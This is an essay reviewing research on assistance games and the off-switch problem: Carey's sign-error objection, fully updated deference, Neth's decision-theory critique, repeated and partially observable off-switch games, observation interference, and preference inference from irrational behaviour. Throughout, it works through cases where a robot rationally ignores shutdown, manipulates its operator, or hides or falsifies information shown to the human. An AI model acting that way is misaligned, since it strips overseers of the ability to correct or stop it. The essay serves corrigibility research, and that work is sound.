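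The theorem about a faultless human still holds despite the sign error, because a faulty robot that took her to be faultless would merely be indifferent between waiting and acting. Carey's result needs both the sign error, which removes every reason to wait, and the small ε, which gives the robot a reason not to wait.

A defender of assistance games could answer that the faulty robot isn't uncertain enough. This is correct, and the robot needs surprisingly little extra doubt. If ε is 1 per cent, the human gives the wrong order once in 200 times, so an order to play safe is about 200 times more likely if the risky option is bad than if it is good. A robot that assigned a probability of just over half a per cent to a sign error in its own formula would switch to the safe option on hearing the order.

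But the programmers would have to think of this particular error before they could tell the robot to allow for it. Carey replies that a robot protected in this way would need to be uncertain about everything that could possibly matter. Bayesian reasoning over all possible worlds and values is far beyond any computer, so designers will use shortcuts, and each shortcut could introduce another mistake. He adds that an erroneous prior would cause the same trouble as the sign error, and that a wrong discount rate could cause related problems.

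Soares and colleagues had made the argument two years earlier without using a game. Suppose programmers build a machine that is unsure what satisfies people but certain that its task is to maximise people's internal satisfaction. They expect to correct it by telling it when they are unhappy. The machine would try to find out whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, but it would still resist attempts to stop it from drugging them. It is uncertain only about the questions its programmers left open, so it does not doubt the goal they wrongly treated as settled.

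### Can the robot notice that its model is wrong?

Milli and colleagues wrote that the robot's model is "almost certain" to be incorrect about things as complex as human preferences and behaviour, and then measured what happens when it is.

In their simulations, a human repeatedly orders a robot to take one of ten actions. The value of each action depends on ten features, which the human weights according to her preferences. The robot infers these weights from her orders and takes the action that looks best. When its model is accurate and she is sometimes mistaken, it eventually does better than a robot that always obeys. As it learns, it obeys less, until it follows only the orders that are best for her.

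A wrong list of features changes how obedient a robot is. If the list includes irrelevant features, the robot obeys more than it would with the true model and still ends up doing as well as possible. If the list leaves features out, the robot obeys less than it should and can do worse than one that always obeys. Milli and colleagues wrote that "the autonomy advantage can easily become the rebellion regret" and advised designers to err on the side of too many features.

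They also found that the theoretically optimal robot is more sensitive than a cruder one to wrong assumptions about how often the human errs. The optimal robot combines its prior with the evidence, so assuming the wrong error rate changes what it does. The cruder robot ignores the prior and adopts whichever weights make her orders most probable. As long as her errors follow the noisily rational pattern, it takes the same actions whatever error rate it assumes.

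The cruder robot can also test its own model. It first obeys every order for a trial period, which lasted ten orders in the simulations. For each order, it checks whether the weights that best explain that order alone would also make the ordered action the best one available. If the feature list is complete, nearly every order should pass, because hardly any preferences could explain one that fails. For example, suppose three actions score (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1) on two features. No weights make the middle action better than both of the others, so if the human keeps asking for it, she probably cares about something missing from the list. If too many orders fail, the robot stops using its own judgement and obeys from then on. In the simulations, this improved the results when features were missing and barely worsened them when none were.

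The test would catch even Carey's sign error if the game allowed a trial period. Under the faulty formula, neither value of θ makes the safe option best, so every order to play safe would be evidence against the model. But Carey's game ends after one risky choice, and a machine whose first serious plan is a disaster has no trial period either.

Carey found a different mistake that passes the test. At each step the human chooses between a better action and a worse one. The robot's software treats the two as the same action, and whenever the robot tries to take it, the worse one happens. The human always orders the better action. The robot records that she ordered the only action it recognises, as it predicted, so its model looks perfect. After the trial period it keeps taking the worse action for ever, with no limit to the total loss. If the better action is shutdown, the robot never shuts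 down.

An attentive human might see during the trial that the robot was doing the wrong thing. She still couldn't correct it, because the robot would interpret every order she gave using the same faulty categories. The check compares her orders with the robot's description of them, which is itself mistaken.

### A wrong model of influence

A machine can also be wrong about how it affects the person who gives the orders. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, constructed a pair of games in which this matters. An operator wants one of three things, numbered 0, 1 and 2 and equally likely, and she tells the machine which. Before she speaks, the machine chooses whether to manipulate her. If it leaves her alone, she reports truthfully. In one game manipulation shifts her report up by one place, with 2 wrapping round to 0. In the other it shifts her report down by one. (The paper's text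 describes the operator in the latter game as truthful even when the machine manipulates her, but the policy it calls best for that game makes sense only with a downward shift.)

A machine that leaves the operator alone and does as she asks earns an expected 2/3 in both games. One that manipulates her and then correctly undoes the shift earns more. If it mistakes each game for the other, its correction always picks something she didn't want, and it earns −2/3, which is worse than the 0 from shutting down. According to Carey and Everitt, an assistance-game machine manipulates her in either case and chooses its correction based on which game it thinks is more likely.

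That conclusion depends on how much successful manipulation is worth. Suppose it is worth 1. A machine that assigns probability q to the game it favours then expects q − (2/3)(1 − q) from manipulating, which exceeds 2/3 only if q is above 80 per cent. A machine with well-founded doubts would leave the operator alone. As with the sign error, the harm comes from confidence that the evidence doesn't justify, and the machine can't detect that its confidence is unjustified.

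This machine pays close attention to what the operator says, unlike the robot with the wrong sign. But it misunderstands what her words mean after it has interfered with her, and her next report will be distorted in the same way.

### Did the programme ever claim otherwise?

The Berkeley group never claimed to have solved Carey's case, and it had pointed out the gap before he attacked it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warned that an agent too confident in its evaluations "will be difficult to correct", and they listed misspecification as future work. Milli and colleagues measured the damage misspecification does and proposed a remedy, also before Carey wrote.

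The defence holds for the theorems but is less convincing for some of the accompanying claims. The off-switch paper says, for example, that the assistance-game approach "naturally leads to corrigible incentives". "Corrigible" comes from Soares and colleagues, whose central aim was to let programmers correct their own mistakes in specifying the machine. A robot that accepts correction only if its programmers made no serious mistake is not corrigible in that sense.

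Russell's later accounts acknowledge the problem more formally. In both *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* and his 2022 essay, he qualified the claim that the robot has non-negative value, making it depend on the "support and bias" of the robot's prior. The sign error is a failure of support, because the faulty robot's prior in effect allows the risky option to be worth 2 or 54 and gives no probability to the true value of −50. So for the claim about value, the verdict on Carey's main objection is *accepted as a condition*.

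This condition does not rule out Carey's case of a robot that cannot tell two actions apart. Such a robot may have a perfect prior over what the human wants and still do the wrong thing every time. No condition on the prior can rule out a fault in how the robot classifies or carries out its own actions.

The claim about shutdown has no such condition. Russell requires only that the robot be uncertain about the human's preferences, and Carey's faulty robot meets this requirement because it doesn't know whether the risky option is worth 2 or 54. Yet it still expects to lose by allowing shutdown. Its average estimate of the option's value is 28, so if it thinks the human will stop it by mistake once in 200 times, it expects to lose 0.14 by waiting. Its uncertainty gives it no reason to wait, because it is sure that the option is good. The essay appeared more than four years after Carey's paper,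 so the verdict for the shutdown result is *left unmentioned*.

### A small part that has to work

A blunter reply to Carey is that any method fails if people build it wrongly. He accepts this, since nobody could expect a shutdown button to work unless some part of the machine worked correctly. But he objects to how much has to be right in an assistance game, where obedience may depend on the prior, the reward function and the way the robot classifies actions. People want a shutdown button for cases where one of these is wrong.

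The difference can be large. Suppose a machine has 50 parts, each with a 99 per cent chance of being free of serious error, and that errors in different parts are independent. An off button that needs all 50 parts to be sound has about a 60 per cent chance of working, compared with 99 per cent for a button that depends on just one. Real errors are seldom independent, and nobody knows the true figures, but "any method can fail" is equally true of both designs, so it doesn't help us choose between them.

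Carey therefore asked for a shutdown module small and simple enough that engineers could rigorously verify its code. He wanted three things to hold even when the reward function, the prior or the set of actions contained mistakes:

- the module can override whatever the machine is doing;
- the machine has no incentive to remove, damage or ignore the module;
- the machine has some small incentive to keep the module.

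Verifying the module's code can establish only the first of these. The other two concern the machine's goals, which depend on the parts that may be faulty. In Carey's own games, a robot with a working hard-coded button had a reason to avoid it and went round it. Russell warns against relying on such a safeguard in his loophole principle, and Soares and colleagues compared the mistake to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element to counteract the heating coil.

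So the blunt reply has some force against Carey, who described what a robust button should do without designing one. But he thought it "quite feasible" to describe a system within the assistance-game framework that would meet his demand, and he didn't see the demand as a reason to abandon the programme.

Six years later, Carey and Everitt reported that nobody had yet found an algorithm that gave a machine an incentive to accept correction across plausible toy examples. They defined a standard for such a machine by its behaviour, whatever it believes. The machine must shut down whenever the human asks. It must ensure that she does ask whenever letting it continue would be worse for her than stopping it. And shutting it down must do her no harm on average, so that it cannot protect itself by becoming indispensable. They proved that any machine meeting all three requirements has non-negative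 expected value for the human.

An assistance-game machine aims to shut down when that is best for the human, which is different from obeying her whenever she tells it to shut down. The two standards often lead to the same behaviour if the machine's model is right, but if the model is wrong, only an obedient machine will stop when she tells it to.

Carey and Everitt also gave an algorithm that meets their standard by maximising any chosen reward subject to the three requirements. But to check the last two, the machine has to know what is good for the human, and they admitted that an algorithm which takes her true utility function as an input does not protect against errors in that function. Requiring obedience alone avoids this difficulty because the machine then needs only a correct idea of what shutting down means, though even this is hard for a system that runs an electricity network or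 has handed its work to other machines.

Their proofs also show that if there is any chance that a machine would disobey a shutdown request, then for any level of loss, there are human preferences under which its expected result is worse. A cap on the harm from a wrong model would therefore have to come from outside the machine's reasoning, for instance from a limit on what it has the power to do.

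Later papers on the off-switch game have relaxed other assumptions. *Will an AI with Private Information Allow Itself to Be Switched Off?* (2024), by Garber, Subramani and colleagues including Russell, drops the assumption that the human knows everything the machine knows. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the human signals her preferences to a robot that estimates her utilities with a machine-learning model. The paper proves that when she is less than fully rational, the robot will leave its switch alone only if it is uncertain. In its worked example both players know the prior, which the paper calls unlikely in real applications. It leaves open what effect a different prior would have, and whether designers could use what they know about people to build priors that favour deferring to them. Such a prior would have helped Carey's robot only if the prior had allowed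 for the risky option being worth −50.

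## What else does the shutdown result depend on?

A robot may have a good reason to ignore an order to shut down even if its programmers have made no mistakes, meaning that its prior includes the truth, its formulas are right, and it knows how often the human errs. The off-switch theorem also assumes that the robot has no better way to learn than by asking, that asking has no downside, that the game lasts one round, and that the human knows at least as much about the situation as the robot does.

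### When the robot has a better way to learn

In the hotel example, waiting for Harriet's answer is worth 8 more than booking at once. That difference is the value of information, and it would be zero if no answer could change what the robot does. This is why, as Carey notes, the incentive to obey a shutdown order depends on the order being informative.

A robot that defers in order to learn may stop deferring once it can learn in some other way. Eliezer Yudkowsky and his colleagues at MIRI call this the problem of fully updated deference. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains the problem using an example about office supplies and includes an exchange about it between Yudkowsky and Russell.

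In the example, a robot thinks people are equally likely to want blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. It starts on blue paperclips, and its programmer shouts and lunges for the off switch. The robot concludes that blue was wrong. The table shows a score out of 100 for each option it now has. The last two scores are invented for illustration.

| What the robot does next | Expected value |
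|---|---|
| Guesses between red paperclips and yellow staples | 50 |
| Makes half of each | 50 |
| Shuts down and leaves people to get what they want | 70 |
| Stays on, finds out which they want, and makes it | 95 |

The case for deference compares shutdown with the two options above it, and shutdown is the best of the three. Yudkowsky's argument adds the option in the last row. The robot has learned from the programmer's order that blue was wrong, and it can use that information without shutting down. It can also predict this in advance, so it has a reason to resist shutdown now, while it is still uncertain.

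The robot would prefer shutdown if it expected people to do better without it than with it acting on all the evidence. It might expect this if people were going to repair it and switch it on again. But it would have to believe the repaired version could learn something it couldn't, and a robot that trusts its own model has no reason to believe that.

Russell's essays grant the premise of this argument, that a machine can average over any uncertainty it can't resolve. Uncertainty alone therefore doesn't make a machine defer. The human's order must also be able to resolve some of that uncertainty, and the machine must have no easier way to resolve it. The essays don't draw this conclusion where they state the shutdown result.

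In the 2022 exchange, he replied that the off-switch theorem already covers Yudkowsky's case. Whatever the robot plans to do, even if it only plans to keep observing, it does at least as well by announcing the plan and letting the human decide. If observing is certain to be harmless, he saw no problem with it. If observing might do harm, perhaps because the robot is blocking a railway line, the robot has a reason to ask.

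He is right about the game in the theorem. A faultless human stops a plan exactly when it is worse for her than shutdown, so the robot can't gain by going round her, however long and clever the plan is. But a small departure from that game is enough to change the result. Take the earlier action that is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise. Suppose the robot can find out for itself which it is, at a cost of c, provided that it keeps the human away from the switch while it does so. If she errs with probability e, then

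- waiting for her decision is worth 6 − 10e;
- finding out for itself is worth 6 − c.

When e is zero, the robot should ask her. When e is 0.05, it prefers to inquire for itself if doing so lowers the payoff by less than 0.5. Without that option, it would defer to anyone who erred less than 40 per cent of the time.

If the robot's model is right, the human gains from being ignored. With an inquiry that costs 0.2, she gets 5.8 on average instead of 5.5. This is the standard reply to the objection: a machine with a correct model of what people want doesn't need to defer to them. Astral Codex Ten calls such a machine a "sovereign", one so good that nobody would want to stop it, and contrasts it with a corrigible machine. Yudkowsky agreed that learning preferences, instead of programming them in, is progress towards a sovereign. But he complained that it brings nobody closer to a corrigible machine,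 because if the programmers left out a line of code, the machine wouldn't let them add it.

The figure of 5.8 is also the robot's own estimate, and it assumes that the inquiry always gives the right answer. If the inquiry is wrong 30 per cent of the time, the human's average falls to 2.8, and she can't reach the switch.

Russell thought that the argument tacitly assumed a bad prior. A machine could become certain of a terrible goal, he said, only if its designers had given every better goal a probability of zero. He added that a slightly wrong goal would do little damage, because 99.9 per cent of what people would get from the right goal would probably still be far more than they could manage unaided. Russell was measuring the loss of value, but the blog post had claimed that a machine would resist shutdown even if its goal were only 0.1 per cent different from ours, which need not mean the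 same thing. A goal that includes 999 of the thousand things people care about but omits breathable air is 0.1 per cent different as a description, yet a machine that pursues it may sacrifice the air entirely.

Yudkowsky also pointed out that a machine will stop looking for evidence before it is certain, once more evidence would be worth less than the effort of getting it. He feared that, under any learning rule that anyone now knows how to write, the average of the remaining possibilities would be disastrous for people. Neither he nor Russell offered a proof. Astral Codex Ten concluded that the two disagreed about whether the machine could end up with a wrong model that nobody could correct. Carey's example of a sign error shows that it could if the programmers make a mistake, so the verdict on Russell's reply is *accepted as a condition*. As in his book, Russell accepts that deference runs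 out and considers this harmless provided that the prior includes the truth, or something very close to it.

### Listening without obeying

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues described the reasoning in their off-switch paper as exactly analogous to a theorem about the value of information. The philosopher Sven Neth examined how far the analogy holds. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, uses the version that I. J. Good proved in 1967. If E stands for the possible answers to a question and f for the available actions, then

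Σ p(E) × max EU(f | E) ≥ max EU(f).

The left side is the expected utility of hearing the answer and then choosing the best action, and the right side is the expected utility of choosing now. The proof requires the chooser to maximise expected utility and to be certain that it will update by Bayes' rule. Hearing the answer must not itself lower utility or change the options or the preferences.

Some decision theories give extra weight to bad outcomes, and Neth notes that a robot built on one of them may refuse to listen. A small example shows how. A plan is worth +10 with probability 0.9 and −10 otherwise, and Harriet's opinion of it is right four times in five. The robot is cautious. It starts from the worst outcome and multiplies each possible improvement by the square of its probability. Acting at once then scores

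−10 + 0.9² × 20 = 6.2.

If the robot asks and Harriet says no, it will still think the plan has a 69 per cent chance of being good, but that isn't enough for so cautious a robot, and it will drop the plan. Asking therefore leads to +10 with probability 0.72, to 0 with probability 0.26 and to −10 with probability 0.02, which scores

−10 + 0.98² × 10 + 0.72² × 10 = 4.8.

So the robot would rather not hear her answer, even though hearing it uses no resources and the robot could ignore what she says. A robot that maximised ordinary expected utility would lose nothing by listening.

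Designers could avoid this by building machines that maximise expected utility. Neth replies that many people are sensitive to risk and may want machines that are too. He also argues that no real machine can be certain of following Bayes' rule, because exact updating takes too much computation. If a machine assigns any probability to updating wrongly, in some situations it does better to refuse free information. This is enough to undermine a proof, but it doesn't show that such situations are common when someone tries to switch a machine off.

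Neth's other objection applies even to a perfect Bayesian. He changes the hotel example so that the robot thinks the booking is equally likely to be worth anything from −10 to +90 to the customer. Booking at once is worth 40. Asking first is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5 if the customer's answer is always right. But if the answer misleads the robot with probability ε, because the line is noisy or because she is lying or deceiving herself, then asking and obeying is worth 40.5 − 41ε. Booking at once is therefore better when ε is above about 1.2 per cent.

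The earlier rule, e < 1 − p, would have allowed an error rate of 10 per cent. The tolerance is lower here because the stakes are uneven. A good booking is worth 45 on average and a bad one costs only 5, so the robot has far more to lose from a mistaken no than from a mistaken yes. For a robot that leans towards acting, the general condition is

e < L / (L + G),

where L is the expected loss that correct refusals would prevent (0.5 in this case) and G is the expected gain from correct approvals (40.5).

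Under the same formula, the robot is more willing to ask about dangerous plans. Neth takes an example from Russell, in which a remedy for climate change permanently turns the sky orange, and imagines a confident robot carrying it out without asking. Suppose the harm if people hate the result is twenty times the benefit if they don't, and 2 per cent of answers are misleading. The robot then acts without asking only if it is more than about 99.9 per cent sure of the plan. That makes the orange sky a much less likely failure than the unwanted hotel, as long as the robot's confidence is justified. But designers would have to choose a prior that keeps the robot from being overconfident, and Neth points out that the off-switch game was supposed to work without their getting such details right.

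His most useful point is that deferring to someone is different from learning from her. A robot that defers gives up the option of going ahead after she says no. At an error rate of 2 per cent, asking and obeying is worth 39.68, while asking and then deciding for itself is worth 40, because the robot makes the booking whatever she says. Good's theorem guarantees only that listening is worthwhile. In the original game, listening and obeying are equivalent because a faultless human's refusal is always right.

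Neth concludes that the programme must either make strong assumptions and prove interesting guarantees about machines that may never exist, or make weak assumptions that cover real machines and prove very little. The Berkeley researchers had already accepted part of this as a condition, in their theorem about erring humans and in Hadfield-Menell's interview with Filan. Russell's essays predate Neth's paper, so we can't infer anything from the fact that they don't discuss other decision theories.

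### A hundred rounds, and the price of a question

A robot that shuts down in the off-switch game gives up only the plan it has just proposed, because the game then ends. In real life it would also give up everything it might have done later. Freedman and Gleave (2022), in *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, extend the game to 100 rounds and give the robot a choice of two actions or doing nothing for a round. The robot proposes one action, and the human tells it to shut down.

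Suppose, for example, that the other action is worth either +1 every time the robot takes it or −1 every time, with equal probability, and that shutting down is worth 0. If the robot does nothing for the rest of the first round and proposes the other action in the second, there is an even chance that the human will approve it. If she does, the robot can gain 1 in each of the remaining 99 rounds, so staying on is worth 49.5 on average. The robot therefore ignores the shutdown order, although it believes the human is perfectly rational and was right to reject the first plan.

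The problem is that the human has only two answers, so "shut down" has to mean both "don't do that" and "stop altogether". Freedman and Gleave therefore add a third answer, "wait", which she should give if the other action is worth having. Then an order to shut down means that nothing the robot could do would be worth more to her than shutdown, so the robot has no reason to stay on.

This repair requires the human to know the value of everything the robot might propose in the next 99 rounds, including plans it hasn't mentioned. If there is a 5 per cent chance that she overlooked a good one, staying on is worth about 0.05 × 99, or nearly 5, and the robot again prefers to ignore her. In a longer game, a smaller chance of an oversight is enough to have this effect.

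Freedman and Gleave recognise that people are bad at judging long plans. They suggest having the human approve only simple actions, one at a time, and only plans under which the robot keeps asking. The robot then has to ask constantly, like the household assistant they imagine, which checks whether it should shut down before it picks up a mug, rinses a plate or touches a cushion. If each question takes the human some time and effort, the best robot will ask only when the answer is worth more than that. In Neth's version of the hotel example, even a faultless answer is worth only 0.5, so the robot books without asking if the burden of a question is greater than that.

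The off-switch game treats asking before acting and obeying an order to stop as one choice, though few people would want an assistant that always did both. Freedman and Gleave show that a robot can obey such an order without always asking before it acts.

They also claim that the failures in their examples are mild. A robot that ignores the order usually pauses or looks for more information, and it is unlikely to carry out the plan the human has just rejected. They suggest treating corrigibility as a matter of degree. It is fair to call the failures mild in their examples, where the robot understands the human correctly and doing nothing is harmless. A commenter on the post objected that the serious failures come from a wrong model, and that approving small actions isn't always safe, since nobody could judge a plan to send data over the internet one bit at a time. Freedman agreed that a wrong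 model of the human is a severe problem. She also clarified that she had meant only that some of the behaviours in the post are nearly corrigible, not that assistance-game machines generally are.

### When the machine knows something the human doesn't

In the original off-switch game, the human knows her own preferences and everything the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption and keeps the others: the human is perfectly rational, asking questions carries no penalty, there is one round, and both players know the rules and the probabilities.

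In the main example, a human wants to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only she knows which. The robot has code for the job that is written for one of the two versions, and only the robot knows which. All four combinations are equally likely. Not running the code is worth 0, and running it has these payoffs.

| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
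| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 (the code fails harmlessly) | +5 |

Suppose the robot always asks. The human can't tell which code it has. On version 1.0, saying yes would be worth −1 on average, so she says no, while on version 2.0 it would be worth +2, so she says yes. Since the versions are equally likely, always asking is worth 1 on average.

The players do better if the robot runs old code at once and asks only about new code. The human answers as before, and the average becomes

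(3 − 1 + 0 + 5) / 4 = 7/4.

This is the best any pair of strategies can achieve, and it requires the robot to bypass the human half the time. On version 2.0 with old code, she would have stopped the robot if she had known what it was doing.

The robot's silence about old code is useful because the human can then infer from a question that the code is new. If the robot could tell her which code it had, she could make every decision herself, and the average would rise to 2. Garber and colleagues prove that, in general, when the robot can tell the human everything it has observed, or when its observations add nothing to hers, there is a best solution in which it always defers. When her observations add nothing to the robot's, there is a best solution in which it never defers.

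A second example shows that the robot does not always defer more as the human learns more. There are now three versions of the operating system and two types of code, A and B, and all six combinations are equally likely.

| | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If the human can see only the first digit of the version number, the robot should always ask. She says yes on version 2.0 and no otherwise, for an average payoff of 1. If she can see the whole number, always asking yields 7/6, but the robot can get 4/3 by running code A without asking and asking only about code B. She then knows that any question is about code B, and she can block it on version 1.0, where running it would lose 5. Giving the human more information therefore makes the robot ask less often.

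Giving the robot less information can also make it defer less, as can letting it send a short message first. In one construction, adding a single possible message makes the robot go from always asking to almost never asking. Designers therefore can't assume that keeping people better informed will make the robot defer more.

Garber and colleagues argue that the lost deference may matter even though the human, by definition, gets the highest possible payoff in these solutions. The payoff in a model may not capture everything a person cares about, in which case a robot that avoids the switch to raise the payoff may be doing something the person would want to stop. Garber and colleagues don't know how often cases like theirs arise in practice.

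### Interfering with what the human sees

A machine can also influence how the human uses the off switch, without touching the switch, by controlling what she knows when she decides. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, ask whether a perfectly aligned assistant would ever do this. They count an action as interference with observations if another action would have had the same effects on the world and given the human more information.

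In one example, a human asks an assistant for a list of the versions of CUDA, Nvidia's software for running programs on graphics chips, that she can install. Only some versions work with her other software, and only the assistant has that information. It can't send her a message, but it can remove items from the list. Its best policy is to remove every version that won't work. If ten versions are available and two work, a human who picks at random succeeds one time in five with the full list and every time with the shortened one.

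Whether this leaves her less informed depends on whether she knows the assistant's policy. If she doesn't, she has lost eight items. If she does, she can work out from the short list which versions work, which she couldn't do from the long one. Emmons and colleagues prove that there is always a best solution in which the assistant's policy as a whole doesn't interfere in this sense. They also show that a human who knows the policy can still form accurate probabilities about the world, so they call this interference rather than deception.

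An assistant may also mislead a human in order to learn her preferences, which is harder to excuse. Suppose it needs to learn whether she prefers machines built around graphics processors or ordinary ones, because it will have to choose for her later. Both machines now on offer are ordinary, but the assistant can make one look like a graphics machine and see which she picks. If she simply picks the one that looks best, this false description is the assistant's best policy. The motive disappears if she can tell the assistant her preference or if the two have agreed on a code, though Emmons and colleagues consider such a code implausible.

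An assistant may also withhold detail to prevent the human's mistakes. In their example, a full manual lists exactly how much better one command option is than another, and a short summary lists only which is better. The better option is worth 1 or 7 with equal probability, and the worse one is worth 0. With the summary, a noisily rational human always chooses between an option worth 4 on average and one worth 0, and she earns 3.93 on average. With the manual she earns only 3.86 on average, because she picks the worse option more often when she knows that the difference is only 1.

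However, if the assistant knows nothing that the human doesn't, there is always a best solution without interference. In one example, the assistant switches on error messages that were off by default, so that the human can see whether an installation failed before she runs an experiment that depends on it. Free and unlimited communication from the assistant also removes the need to hide things from her. But reading takes time, and people and machines may misunderstand each other, so Emmons and colleagues expect the problem to matter even for assistants that can send text messages.

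They also simulated a human choosing among five products, where the assistant knew some facts about the products and the human knew others. The more the assistant knew that she didn't, the more products it was best for it to hide. When her choices were close to random, its best policy was to hide all but one, which amounts to choosing for her.

This interference benefits the human as long as the assistant's information is right. If the assistant is wrong about which versions work, it hides the one she needs, and she can't tell from the list that it has made a mistake. A mistaken assistant would similarly hide evidence that a plan was going badly, and she would then have no reason to press the off switch, even though it worked.

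Russell co-authored both papers. Emmons and colleagues state that Scott Emmons conceived the project, Caspar Oesterheld led the theory, and Russell and Vincent Conitzer advised throughout. Garber and colleagues list five of the six authors, including Russell, under his centre at Berkeley in the version of the off-switch paper published in 2025 at AAAI, a major AI conference. An adviser needn't agree with every sentence, but these are technical papers about the assumptions of the group's own theorem.

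The programme's later work concedes objections about unequal knowledge and repeated play. The off-switch paper calls the assumption that the human knows everything the machine knows "a major limitation" of the earlier results. Its examples also refute the Vienna slides' claim that optimal solutions defer to the human, and they do so even with a correct model and a perfectly rational human. The objection about unequal knowledge is therefore *accepted as a condition*, and the programme's own researchers supplied the proof. The objection about repeated play is *accepted as an open problem*. In 2022 Russell said that MIRI's argument seemed to misunderstand his proposal. The paper he co-wrote two years later cites both that argument and Freedman and Gleave's post when it notes that new incentives to avoid shutdown may arise if the game continues, and it leaves those incentives to future work.

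## Must the machine know how people make mistakes?

In *If We Succeed*, Russell wrote that a machine that learns people's preferences from their behaviour must take account of their "actual cognitive mechanisms". In his example, a chess player who loses has made at least one bad move, but a machine that assumes she is perfectly rational might well conclude that she preferred to lose.

In an assistance game, the robot's human model, the factor P(a | θ) in Bayes' rule, describes those mechanisms. The results on repeated play and unequal knowledge assume that this model is correct. Critics reply that nobody has a correct model and that watching people, however closely, would not provide one.

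### Five explanations of one game

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) divides a person into two parts. The reward function R is what she wants. The planner p turns R into actions and contains all her biases and mistakes. Her behaviour, or policy, is π = p(R). The machine sees only π and has to infer p and R from it.

Many pairs fit the same behaviour. Suppose Harriet is a keen but mediocre chess player who looks two moves ahead and often loses. The pair in each row of this table produces exactly the same moves.

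| What Harriet wants (R) | How she chooses (p) |
|---|---|
| To win | Looks two moves ahead and picks the move that seems best for her goal |
| To lose | Looks two moves ahead and picks the move that seems worst for her goal |
| To make exactly the moves she makes | Picks whatever is most rewarding right now |
| To avoid exactly the moves she makes | Picks whatever is least rewarding right now |
| Nothing | Makes these moves whatever her goal is |

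Watching more games won't show which explanation is right, because all five predict the next game equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann find the same problem even when they assume the machine already knows what the person would do in every situation. Asking Harriet doesn't settle it either, because her answer is one more action, and someone who wanted to lose but did everything backwards would also say "I wanted to win."

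If the machine can't rule out any reward function, the possible damage is large. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem to show that, whatever the machine does, its shortfall under some reward function is at least half of the worst possible shortfall.

When theories fit the data equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it, and they show that choosing the simplest pair doesn't help. The second row differs from the first only by two minus signs, one on the goal and one on the planner, so a person's goals and their exact opposites are about equally simple. The last three rows are about as simple as a pair that fits can be, because any such pair must contain enough information to reproduce Harriet's moves, and these contain hardly anything else. If a short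 program generates her moves, each of those pairs can reuse it.

The correct explanation is probably longer, because it also has to record where Harriet goes wrong and by how much. One known bias is anchoring, in which an irrelevant number changes what people will pay for something. The effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine, and a full description of a person would have to include differences like that. The claim about length is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support with examples rather than a proof, and the argument about minus signs doesn't depend on it. One could design a programming language in which the correct pair is very short, but only by building the answer into the language.

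People read each other's goals fairly well and often agree about who is being irrational. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions about what counts as roughly sensible behaviour, which they can't have learned from observation alone. They call these "normative assumptions" and think a machine could be given some. An assistance game already contains such an assumption, its human model, so they haven't proved that assistance games are impossible. They have shown that somebody must supply the model, and that a model can fit everything people do and still be wrong about what they want.

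### Noisy rationality

Most researchers supply a model called noisy rationality, or Boltzmann rationality. Let Q(s, a; θ) be the total reward that a person with preferences θ can expect if she takes action a in situation s and acts well from then on. The model says that

P(a | s, θ) = exp(β Q(s, a; θ)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, b; θ)),

where the sum runs over every action b open to her. The number β measures her reliability. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she approaches perfect rationality. If two options differ in value by 1, she picks the better one 73 per cent of the time when β is 1 and 99.3 per cent of the time when β is 5.

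Noisy rationality describes slips without a pattern reasonably well, but many human errors have one. Suppose Harriet prefers fruit to cake by 1 unit, but takes cake on 60 days out of 100 because the canteen puts it at eye level. A robot initially considers it equally likely that she prefers fruit by 1 unit or cake by 1 unit, and it assumes noisy rationality with β = 1. Each cake she takes multiplies the odds that she prefers cake by about 2.7, and each piece of fruit divides them by the same amount. At that rate, the odds that she prefers cake are about 7 to 1 after ten days and about 485 million to 1 after a hundred.

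So more evidence makes the robot more certain of the wrong answer. Changing β doesn't help, since the evidence favours cake at every positive value. A robot this certain has no reason to wait for Harriet's approval before it orders the cake.

The same assumption is built into reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers use to train chatbots on people's judgements of which of two answers is better. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) points out that a single fixed β treats every departure from the true reward as random noise. It proposes varying β so that comparisons likely to reflect a bias count for less. In the canteen, this would stop the cake from misleading the robot if the designers knew that eye level mattered, but it wouldn't show the robot that Harriet prefers fruit.

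### How far wrong does the machine go?

No model of human behaviour will ever be perfect, so much depends on whether a slightly wrong model gives a slightly wrong answer or a disastrous one. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which errors each standard model tolerates when the machine has unlimited data. They found that the assumption of perfect rationality tolerates none, while noisy rationality tolerates some.

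| How Harriet differs from the noisily rational model | What the machine is still sure to get right |
|---|---|
| Her β is different | Its ranking of all possible policies |
| Her errors follow another pattern, but the best action is always her most frequent choice | Which policies are best |
| She often favours a worse action, as with the cake | Nothing |
| She discounts the future at a different rate | Nothing |
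| The machine is wrong about what her actions lead to | Nothing |

A wrong β is harmless here because it only changes the scale of the inferred preferences. If Harriet picks one option nine times in ten, a machine that assumes β = 1 infers that this option is better by 2.2, and one that assumes β = 2 infers 1.1. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) relies on this to treat a wrong noise level as a rescaled reward. But until the machine has seen enough of her behaviour, setting β too low makes it expect too many mistakes from her, and it may override an order it should obey. The scale also matters if the machine has to weigh her preferences against something measured differently, such as an electricity bill.

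The bottom rows of the table may look more alarming than they are because they use a strict standard. The inferred reward must have exactly the same best policies as the true one, so a near miss counts as a failure. Skalse and Abate presumed that a slightly wrong discount rate would make the machine's conclusions only slightly wrong.

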